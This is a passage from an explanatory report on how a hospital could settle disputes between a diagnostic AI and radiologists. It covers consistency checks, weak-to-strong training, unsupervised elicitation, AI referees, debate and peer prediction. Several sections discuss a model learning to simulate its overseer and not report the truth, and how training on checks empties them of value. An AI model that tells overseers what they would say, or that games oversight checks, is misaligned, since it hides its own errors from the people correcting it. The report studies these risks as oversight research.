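where e is the classifier's estimated error rate, and the penalty is zero if the result is negative. The program can reduce the penalty by raising e or by lowering the 0.8. Raising e has a cost elsewhere, because other rules link a low error rate to the many phrases on which the classifier agrees with the rest. The program chooses the values that make the weighted sum of all penalties as small as possible.

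As with World 1 and World 2, reversing every true answer and every error rate leaves the penalties for the agreement rules unchanged. Rules about categories often break this symmetry. If the classifiers correctly report that a phrase is neither a city nor an animal, the reversed answers would make it both, which the rules forbid. Where the symmetry remains, Platanios and colleagues, like Jaffe and colleagues, assume that most classifiers do better than chance.

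The test used about 554,000 phrases, six classifiers and seven mutually exclusive categories. The differences between the estimated and true error rates, added up over the classifiers, averaged 0.152 per category (about 2.5 percentage points per classifier), compared with 0.229 for the best competing method. With eleven categories and a mixture of rules, the corresponding figures were 0.180 and 0.291.

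These estimates depend on the rules being true. "Turkey" is both a country and a bird, two of the seven categories, so the country and bird classifiers can both be right about that word and still break the rule.

### Building checks around a disputed case

Suppose the AI reads a scan as pneumonia and the radiologist doesn't. The hospital could ask both whether the lungs look normal, whether the scan shows any infection, and whether it shows pneumonia at a slightly different brightness. A "yes" to pneumonia rules out normal lungs and implies an infection. Mirroring the scan, as Fluri and colleagues mirrored chessboards, would not be a valid check because the heart normally lies to the left, so a mirrored chest is a different medical case.

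Yuan and colleagues automated this step for forecasts. For each question, a language model wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader and narrower events. A second model rejected sets that didn't have the intended relation, including 35 of the 404 sets of alternatives. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each type and found no mistakes. If 5.8% of the approved sets of a type were faulty, there would be only a one-in-twenty chance of finding none in a sample of 50, so the true share is probably lower.

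Both parties should answer the related questions separately and in random order. Otherwise, each can make its own answers match without reassessing the scan. For a radiologist, that may mean mixing the questions into ordinary work over several weeks.

What a failure implies about the dispute depends on how often the party fails when it is right and how often when it is wrong. For the AI, Bayes' rule gives

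new odds that the AI is right = old odds × P(result | AI right) / P(result | AI wrong)

Suppose the AI fails a check in 30% of the disputes it gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, and that q, the probability that the AI is right, starts at 0.50 (odds of 1). A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, so q falls to 0.14. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so q rises only to 0.58. A pass is weak evidence because the AI also passes in 70% of the disputes it gets wrong.

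A radiologist who is right about a scan may still contradict an earlier answer at the end of a long shift, or misread one of the questions. People also break the rules of probability when they are rested. Potash cites the well-known conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Suppose the radiologist therefore fails 20% of checks when right and 40% when wrong. A failure by the radiologist then only doubles the odds that the AI is right. If the two parties' failures are independent once it is fixed who is right, the results combine as follows, starting from 0.50:

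| AI | Radiologist | q after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 0.11 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.25 |
| Passes | Passes | 0.50 |
| Passes | Fails | 0.73 |

When the radiologist and the AI both fail the consistency check, the hospital should side with the radiologist, even though counting violations would give a tie. The AI rarely contradicts itself when it is right, so its failure is stronger evidence of an error than the radiologist's.

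How much a check helps also depends on the starting value of q. In World 1, following the AI except when it fails its check raises the number of disputes decided correctly from 90 to about 104. In World 2, where q starts at 0.40, even a pass raises q only to 0.475, so the overseer's answer remains the better choice whatever the result, and the check doesn't change any decisions.

The share of disputes in which the AI fails its check could give the hospital weak evidence about which world it is in. With the same failure rates, the AI would fail its check in 15% of disputes in World 1 and 20% in World 2. Among 150 disputes, that is a difference of seven or eight failures, while chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

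The larger difficulty is that measuring the 30% and 5% rates requires cases with trusted labels. Disputed scans are probably harder than those cases, so the AI may contradict itself more often on them even when it is right. Suppose it does so 10% of the time instead of 5%. In World 1, it would then fail the consistency check in 18% of disputes, and the hospital, still assuming 5%, would estimate q at 0.48 and wrongly conclude that the overseer is the better judge. A small set of disputes settled by a biopsy or a later outcome is therefore much more useful for setting these rates than a large set of easy scans.

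### Does consistency go with accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy. The most informative check was whether the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equaled the probability of both. Forecasters that violated this rule more tended to be less accurate. Violations had a correlation with the Brier score, where higher is worse, of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles.

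Other checks were much less useful. The check comparing an event with its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were slightly less accurate. All ten checks together gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship. However, errors on a general knowledge exam had lower correlations with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38).

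These figures are useful for choosing between forecasters, but a deferral rule has to choose between answers to a particular question. Potash's results are more relevant to that choice. Within each of the seven models, answers with larger inconsistencies tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. On questions with a large inconsistency, the average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as on questions with almost none.

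Part of this is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Which estimate was closer depended on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates were badly inconsistent, the answer calculated from its other probabilities was closer to the truth than its direct answer in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure was only 28%, so its direct answer was usually better. A hospital therefore needs separate failure rates for each AI, and probably for each new version.

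The checks also found little to measure in the most consistent models. GPT-6.1 Sol had a large inconsistency in two of 130 tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one in four of them. Potash found that both models still made errors on questions they answered consistently.

### Consistent but wrong

An AI that has learned to mistake a harmless scar for pneumonia can give perfectly consistent answers. It will report an infection, deny that the lungs look normal and give the same diagnosis when the image's brightness changes. A radiologist who has learned to ignore an early sign of disease can be just as consistent. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks is no reason to trust a model completely.

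Asking more questions may not help if the same errors pass every check. Suppose 30% of the AI's errors are careless slips, which fail every check, and the rest are settled misconceptions, which pass every check. Suppose also that the 5% of correct answers that fail one check fail all the others. The first pass then raises q from 0.50 to 0.58, and four more passes leave it there. If each check gave independent evidence, five passes would raise q to 0.82. Checks that depend on different knowledge are more likely to expose a misconception. For example, a question about an earlier scan of the same patient might reveal that the scar was already there.

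A forecaster can also pass some consistency checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies several of their checks, including the one requiring the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%.

Efforts to make models more consistent have often left their accuracy unchanged. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must sum to 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit one or two rules better, but found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with other rules.

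Yuan and colleagues measured the difference with the GPT-5.1 forecasts. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model that reconciled them without special training also removed every violation, but made the score 4.0% worse. The largest improvement in the score, 9.3%, came from a model trained on both real outcomes and consistency that also read the reasoning behind each forecast. This model reduced violations by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from comparing the evidence behind the forecasts.

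Training an AI to pass a check can also destroy the check's value as evidence. If training reduces the AI's failure rate on wrong answers from 30% to 5%, the same as its rate on right answers, a failure no longer changes q. The hospital should therefore keep some rules out of training and use only those to judge disputes. Paleka and colleagues found that gains on one rule did not reliably carry over to others, so an AI trained on some rules may still fail the others. They also suggest using a second AI to look for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

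## Drawing on what the stronger model already knows

A consistency check can expose a mistake, but it doesn't supply the right answer. Researchers have therefore tried to use what a large model learned during pretraining, its initial training on general data, to label difficult cases. A model pretrained on medical textbooks and journals may contain the information needed to settle a disputed scan, even if later training taught it to answer as radiologists do.

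In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from a less capable supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will not copy the supervisor's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that surpass them. They argue that the labels only have to indicate which of the strong model's existing abilities the task calls for, rather than teach it the task, and that flawed labels may be good enough for this.

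### Three models and the gap between them

Each experiment compares three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune, meaning train further, on correct labels.
- The strong student is a large model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's answers to new questions.
- The strong ceiling is the same large model, fine-tuned on correct labels instead.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling's:

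PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervising the much larger Qwen-14B. On science questions the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, so the PGR was 46%.

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and students usually recovered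 about 10%. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference among their open questions.

PGR is also relevant to disputes, because on yes-or-no questions the student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when it is right in more than half of the cases where they differ. In the science example, the supervisor erred on 35.3% of questions and the student on 22.1%. If they never erred on the same question, the student was right in 35.3 of every 57.4 disputes, or 61%. Any shared errors would make that share higher. A hospital can't do this calculation for its own scans, because measuring all three accuracies requires trusted labels.

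### A loss that lets the student disagree

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. In practice, students train briefly on limited data and copy only some of the errors. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 65% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must have copied the supervisor's errors on at least 10% of the questions.

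The copying gets worse as training goes on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that moment required correct labels, and stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels captured only about a third of the gain.

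Their remedy is an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even where the label contradicts it. Lang and colleagues write the training target for an input x as

(1 − α) · w(x) + α · s(x)

Here w(x) is the probability that the supervisor assigns to "yes", and s(x) is the student's current answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose a radiologist's label gives pneumonia a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3, which is the opposite diagnosis. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student becomes less certain but still predicts pneumonia.

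With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain came mainly from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

The formula also protects the student's mistakes. With α at 0.5, the target for a scan is never on the opposite side of one half from the student's answer. If the student outputs 0.9 because it mistook a scar for pneumonia, the radiologist's correct label on that scan can't reverse the diagnosis by itself, so labels on other scans would have to.

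Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on some tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Lang and colleagues found that the student scored 65.9% with ordinary training but only 62.2% with the confidence loss, below the 64.9% of its GPT-2 supervisor. Its PGR was therefore negative, at −11%, and it was wrong in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with the supervisor.

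Other remedies worked on only some tasks. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labels its data, helped on chess but not on reward modelling. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. They describe their methods as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy.

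### Reading a verdict on disputed cases

A hospital could use weak-to-strong training to produce proxy labels. It would fine-tune the pretrained model underlying its AI on radiologists' past readings, then record whether the fine-tuned model's reading of each disputed scan matches the radiologist's or the AI's. The model that labels a disputed scan should not have been trained on that scan, because its training data would then have included the radiologist's answer. To avoid this, the hospital can split its records in two, fine-tune one copy of the model on each half, and use each copy to label the disputes in the other half.

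Alternatively, it could train only on the 850 agreed cases. These labels are probably more accurate than the radiologist's labels as a whole, and they don't favour either party in a dispute. But they are identical in World 1 and World 2, so the trained model would give the same verdicts on the 150 disputed cases in both. Those verdicts can be better than a guess only if pretraining taught the model something about how scans relate to disease that isn't in the hospital's records.

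When the hospital retrains the AI's own underlying model and uses it to judge who was right, the judgment draws on the same knowledge as the AI's original answer. If pretraining led the model to confuse scars with pneumonia, the retrained version will probably confuse them too, and its agreement with the AI will look like confirmation. Suppose it agrees with the AI in 90% of the disputes the AI got right and in 80% of those the AI got wrong. Its agreement then raises q, the probability that the AI is right, from 0.50 to only 0.53. A verdict for the radiologist is more informative and lowers q to 0.33, provided that the model didn't simply learn to copy radiologists. A model with different pretraining would be more independent of the AI, though it may share the same misconceptions.

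Unlabelled data may not be enough to tell whether training on weak labels even helps at all. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear models that predict a number and are scored by squared error. In their example, u, z and v are three coin tosses, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

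If the truth is ½u + v, the student has dropped a correct part of the label, and its average squared error is 4.25, higher than the supervisor's 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the dropped part was wrong, and the student's error is 8.25, lower than the supervisor's 11.25. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases. A few correct labels can distinguish the two cases, and Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how much the unlabelled data leave undetermined, not on the size of the student's representation.

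### Skipping the overseer's label when the model knows the answer

Lang and colleagues object to using the weak label for every question. In their selective version, the strong model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. If P(IK) is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

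This is almost a deferral rule, but it chooses a training label rather than a final decision. Like Chow's rule, it doesn't depend on how likely the supervisor is to be right.

The selective method was more accurate than the confidence loss on all three tasks Lang and colleagues tried. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.3% on the science questions, from 62.2% to 68.6% on BoolQ, and from 73.4% to 75.1% on a common-sense reading test.

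However, the predictor of P(IK) needs trusted labels. To train it, Lang and colleagues had the strong model answer science questions with known answers from another dataset, ARC. They marked each correct answer as known and each incorrect one as unknown, and trained the model to predict the mark. The hospital's equivalent would be a set of scans whose diagnoses were settled by biopsy or later outcome.

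The extra labels seem to explain much of the improvement. In a control experiment with a somewhat stronger supervisor, the researchers trained the predictor alongside the student but did not use it to choose labels. The control achieved three quarters of the full method's gain over ordinary weak-to-strong training on the science questions, two thirds on BoolQ and over a third on the reading test.

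A predictor trained on one kind of question may also fail on another. Lang and colleagues measured how often the predictor gave a higher score to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, where guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% on the other science questions, 79% on BoolQ, and 48% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Training on GSM8K itself raised the GSM8K figure only to 69%. Disputed scans may differ from settled ones in much the same way, and the predictor could be useless on them with no sign that it was failing.

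### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without the overseer's labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. It scores a set by

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

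The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute it, the researchers take each example in turn, show the model all the other labelled examples, ask for the missing label, and record the probability the model gives to the label in the set. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as marking two different answers to one math problem as correct. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

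Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to mark these true or false, but only four are consistent, because exactly one claim in each opposing pair can be true. Two of those four score lower on mutual predictability because they rate honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, as more harmless. That leaves the sensible labelling and its exact reverse, much like World 1 and World 2, and the choice between them has to come from the model's existing idea of harmlessness.

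Testing every possible labelling of thousands of examples would take far too long, so ICM improves one labelling step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and favours unlabelled ones that are logically related to labelled ones.
3. It gives that example the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
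4. If this creates a contradiction, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it still accepts the change with probability exp(ΔU/T), where ΔU is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that drops over time.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

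Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck on a mediocre labelling. With the settings in the paper, ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 1% of the time after 2,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels from other sources. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

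| Task | Trusted labels | Crowd labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of trusted labels on three tasks and beat crowd labels on the fourth, which used chatbot replies. The answer key for that task was the majority vote of four people, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on human labels.

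The blog task comes closest to a dispute in which the AI's answer should prevail. Five human annotators got only about 60% right, although their labels never contradicted each other. The model trained with ICM got 79.7% right. By the earlier calculation, the model must have been right in roughly two thirds or more of its disputes with the annotators. Wen and colleagues could check who was right because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

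ICM also helped train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic model, so they measure which replies that model preferred rather than which were correct.

ICM fails when the model doesn't already have a suitable concept. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem containing the word "sun" and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because that preference wasn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. A sign of disease that is absent from the pretraining data would be just as hard to recover. The benchmark results may also overstate how well the method works, since the models could have seen similar questions during pretraining. Wen and colleagues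 couldn't inspect the pretraining data of the Llama models they used, but they note that the assistant's training data were certainly not in Claude's pretraining data.

### Stress tests with more realistic data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy in three ways: truth is the most prominent pattern in them, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages.

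To limit costs, they tested a simpler relative of ICM, in which the model labels some examples, uses them as a guide to label more, and repeats. They also tested probes, small classifiers that read the answer from a model's internal activations. Some probes learned without labels, and others learned from labelled easy examples in the hope that they would also work on hard ones.

Canavan and colleagues made something other than truth prominent by adding a line to each mathematics problem saying that a professor favoured one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. In a test of whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning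 better than their factual correctness. A referral letter that says "suspected pneumonia" could influence a model much as the professor's stated preference did.

Methods trained on mostly safe computer commands had trouble recognising malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them scored 75% or less. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons instead was unaffected by the imbalance, and reached 87% with a large model but only 67% with a smaller one. Results were less uniform on mathematics problems, where some probes did worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were wrong. Screening data are also very unbalanced, as fewer than 1% of the women in the MASAI trial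 had a cancer found at screening.

To test how methods handle questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low truth scores and the value judgments scores in the middle. They measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share approaches 100% when a method behaves as intended and is 50% when it scores both kinds of statement alike. Every method scored below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. On a scan that nobody could read, such a method might give a confident verdict where an honest expert panel would answer "cannot tell".

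Combining several probes, or adding some labelled easy examples, helped in places but didn't solve any of the three problems reliably.

These results don't refute ICM directly, because the tests didn't include ICM, fine-tuning, or weak-to-strong training. They also used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which are far behind the best current systems. Newer models may represent truth, people's opinions, or both more prominently. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind would go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no answer key to reveal the errors.

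### Unfamiliar cases and errors that more data cannot remove

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. To imitate this, they trained the weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label images with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor, which means the supervisor was right more often than the student when the two disagreed.

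Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while the student trains. The student starts with the images on which all the supervisors agree before moving on to the rest. Jeon and colleagues explain that without that start, the student may put too much weight on whichever supervisor most resembles its own untrained guesses, which would be another way for a model to favour its own answers in a dispute. RAVEN outperformed other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, and the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. But errors that all the supervisors share enter training at the first stage, because that stage uses the images on which they agree.

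More data may not fix such errors. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study label refinement, in which the strong model sees a batch of weakly labelled examples and writes new labels. They ask whether the method is consistent, meaning that its result approaches the right one as the data grow.

They assume that a pretrained model is a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as a careful style of diagnosis and a careless one. The weak examples help the model infer which concept the task calls for, but it sometimes infers the wrong one. Suppose the task calls for the careful style, which is right 95% of the time, but the model still gives a weight of 10% to the careless style, which is right 50% of the time. The refined labels will be right in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of cases. If the examples in the prompt stay equally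 ambiguous, refining the labels of a million scans will only bring the share that are correct closer to 90.5%.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that ordinary weak-to-strong training is also inconsistent under their assumptions, because it averages two flawed sources. They describe a procedure that avoids both problems by using the weak labels to identify which concept the task needs, then taking that concept from the strong model. The concepts must be distinct enough to separate and match up, and the authors call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small experiment on teaching a model to adopt a persona, the procedure transferred the persona without loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary training made the model less accurate and refinement transferred the persona only partly.

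### Telling the truth or predicting the overseer

Burns and colleagues take up a worry that Paul Christiano and others raised in theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A model trained on human labels may learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. Christiano and his co-authors call such a model a "human simulator". In a hospital, it would report what the radiologist would conclude from the scan.

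The hospital's 1,000 cases show why training can favour this outcome. In World 1, the radiologist is right in 860 of them. If the hospital trains on the radiologist's labels, a model that perfectly simulates the radiologist matches all 1,000 labels, while a model that always reports the truth matches only 860 and is penalised for each of the radiologist's mistakes.

Training on agreed cases removes most of that penalty but doesn't tell the hospital which kind of model it has. Consider three models, each of which follows its own rule without error:

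| What the model reports | Matches on the 850 agreed cases | Side it takes in the 150 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist would say | 850 | Always the radiologist's |
| What the AI would say | 850 | Always the AI's |
| The truth | 800 | The AI's in 90 (World 1) or 60 (World 2) |

The models in the first two rows fit the agreed cases equally well but give opposite answers in every dispute. A model that always gives the correct answer fits slightly worse, because both parties were wrong in 50 of the agreed cases. The kind of model that training produces depends on what pretraining made easiest to learn.

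ICM can't rule out a simulator either, because "what a radiologist would say" is also a coherent concept. A simulator's labels can be highly predictable from one another and free of contradictions, like those of the annotators who misjudged the bloggers.

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. The researchers warn that their results may be too optimistic, because their students had never trained to predict the answers of small models, whereas models pretrained on human writing have had much practice at predicting people. For example, a medical AI trained on radiologists' reports has practised predicting the people who will oversee it.

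A complete simulator would be easy to notice, since it would agree with the radiologist in all 150 disputes. One that imitates the radiologist only on faint opacities would be much harder to spot. It could agree with the AI in 60 disputes over other findings, and the records would not show whether its answers about the opacities were true. To find out, the hospital needs trusted labels for some faint opacities that the radiologist misread. If biopsies or later scans have shown that the AI was right about ten of them, a simulator will get all ten wrong.

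## Using other AI models as referees

A hospital can also show its disputed scans to AI models that took no part in the original decisions and use their verdicts as proxy labels. Such a referee costs much less than a panel of radiologists. It can judge the dispute directly or after two other models have debated the case. It can also supply the probabilities for peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict the answers of others. In each role, it is most useful if its errors differ from those of the AI and the overseer.

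### A stronger model as judge

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had marked from 0 to 7. A mark of 6 or more counted as a pass. Three inexpensive models marked every proof against a correct solution, and a proof passed only if all three models passed it. Their joint verdict differed from the human one on 121 proofs.

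Grayzel then gave 40 of these disputes to GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, without showing it the human mark or the judges' marks.

| Dispute | Re-graded by GPT-5.5 | Sided with the AI judges | Sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges passed, human failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Judges failed, human passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) | 22 (55%) |

Even if GPT-5.5 never made a mistake, 40 cases would be too few to show which side was right more often, because the 95% confidence interval around 45% runs from about 30% to 60%. The sample contains too many disputes of the first kind, which make up 45 of the 121, and weighting the two kinds by their true numbers gives 48%.

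Grayzel has further reasons not to treat the result as a ruling on who was right. GPT-5.5 typically accepted the outline of a proof, then based its decision on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Human graders make the same kind of decision, and a better mathematician has no special authority over it.

The marking scale also created some of the disputes. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 proofs that they passed and the human failed had a human mark of 4 or 5. A model that found such a proof mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that one of these proofs should fail, it gave 0 or 1, so the two still disagreed about how good the proof was. A hospital could have the same problem if its AI and its radiologists use different thresholds for "pneumonia".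 It should settle on one threshold before using a referee.

These judges also had a correct solution to compare with, and nobody has one for a disputed scan. Without it, a judge has to work out its own answer and see which party agrees. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a judge cannot credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. In the study, leading models from several companies marked other models' answers, and each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. A referee that knows less than the AI will therefore tend to rule against it in the disputes where the AI's extra knowledge matters most.

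### Debate before a judge

In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not find the answer alone would recognise the better argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.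 The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In one experiment, instead of a debate, people took part in a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one of the two answers.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
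|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people who judged a debate and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the loss for Gemma, a small open model. The changes for consultancy, Gemini and Claude could be due to chance.

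Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so debate gave them little new information. When the researchers instructed models to start from a false belief, the effect of debate varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models may have been following the instruction to hold that belief, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model revises a belief of its own.

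For disputed cases, the human result is encouraging but small. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time, whichever side is correct, a verdict for the AI raises q, the probability that the AI is right, from 0.50 to only 0.58. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A hospital could use such verdicts as labels and leave the other disputes undecided, though the labelled disputes would probably be the easier ones.

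People were still much less accurate after a debate than GPT-5.2 was without one. That doesn't make GPT-5.2 the better referee for scans, because its training data could not have included the answer to a disputed scan. The debaters are also less likely to have that answer. The researchers wrote the study's statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

When a hospital shows radiologists the AI's explanation of its reading and nobody argues the other side, the radiologists are judging a consultancy, which did not make people more accurate. A second copy of the AI could argue for the overseer's reading, using the overseer's written reasons.

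### Scoring answers by what they predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to compare language models without an answer key. One model's answer is the source, which receives the score. Another model's answer to the same question is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

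log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the expert initially gives a 40% chance that the target will report pneumonia. The source describes a shadow in the left lung, and the expert raises its estimate to 60%. If the target does report pneumonia, the source scores log 0.60 − log 0.40 = 0.41, using natural logarithms. A vague answer that raised the estimate only to 42% would score 0.05, and a misleading one that lowered it to 20% would score −0.69. Each model serves as both source and target, and its final score is the average over all pairings and experts.

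The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict less informed ones. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who fell for the trick can't work out the right solution.

### What the truthfulness theorem guarantees

Imagine two models that each privately read a scan as "pneumonia" or "clear". Both readings are equally common, the models read a scan the same way 80% of the time, and everyone knows these figures. The source privately reads "pneumonia". If it says so, the expert expects the target to say "pneumonia" with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the source's expected score is

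0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

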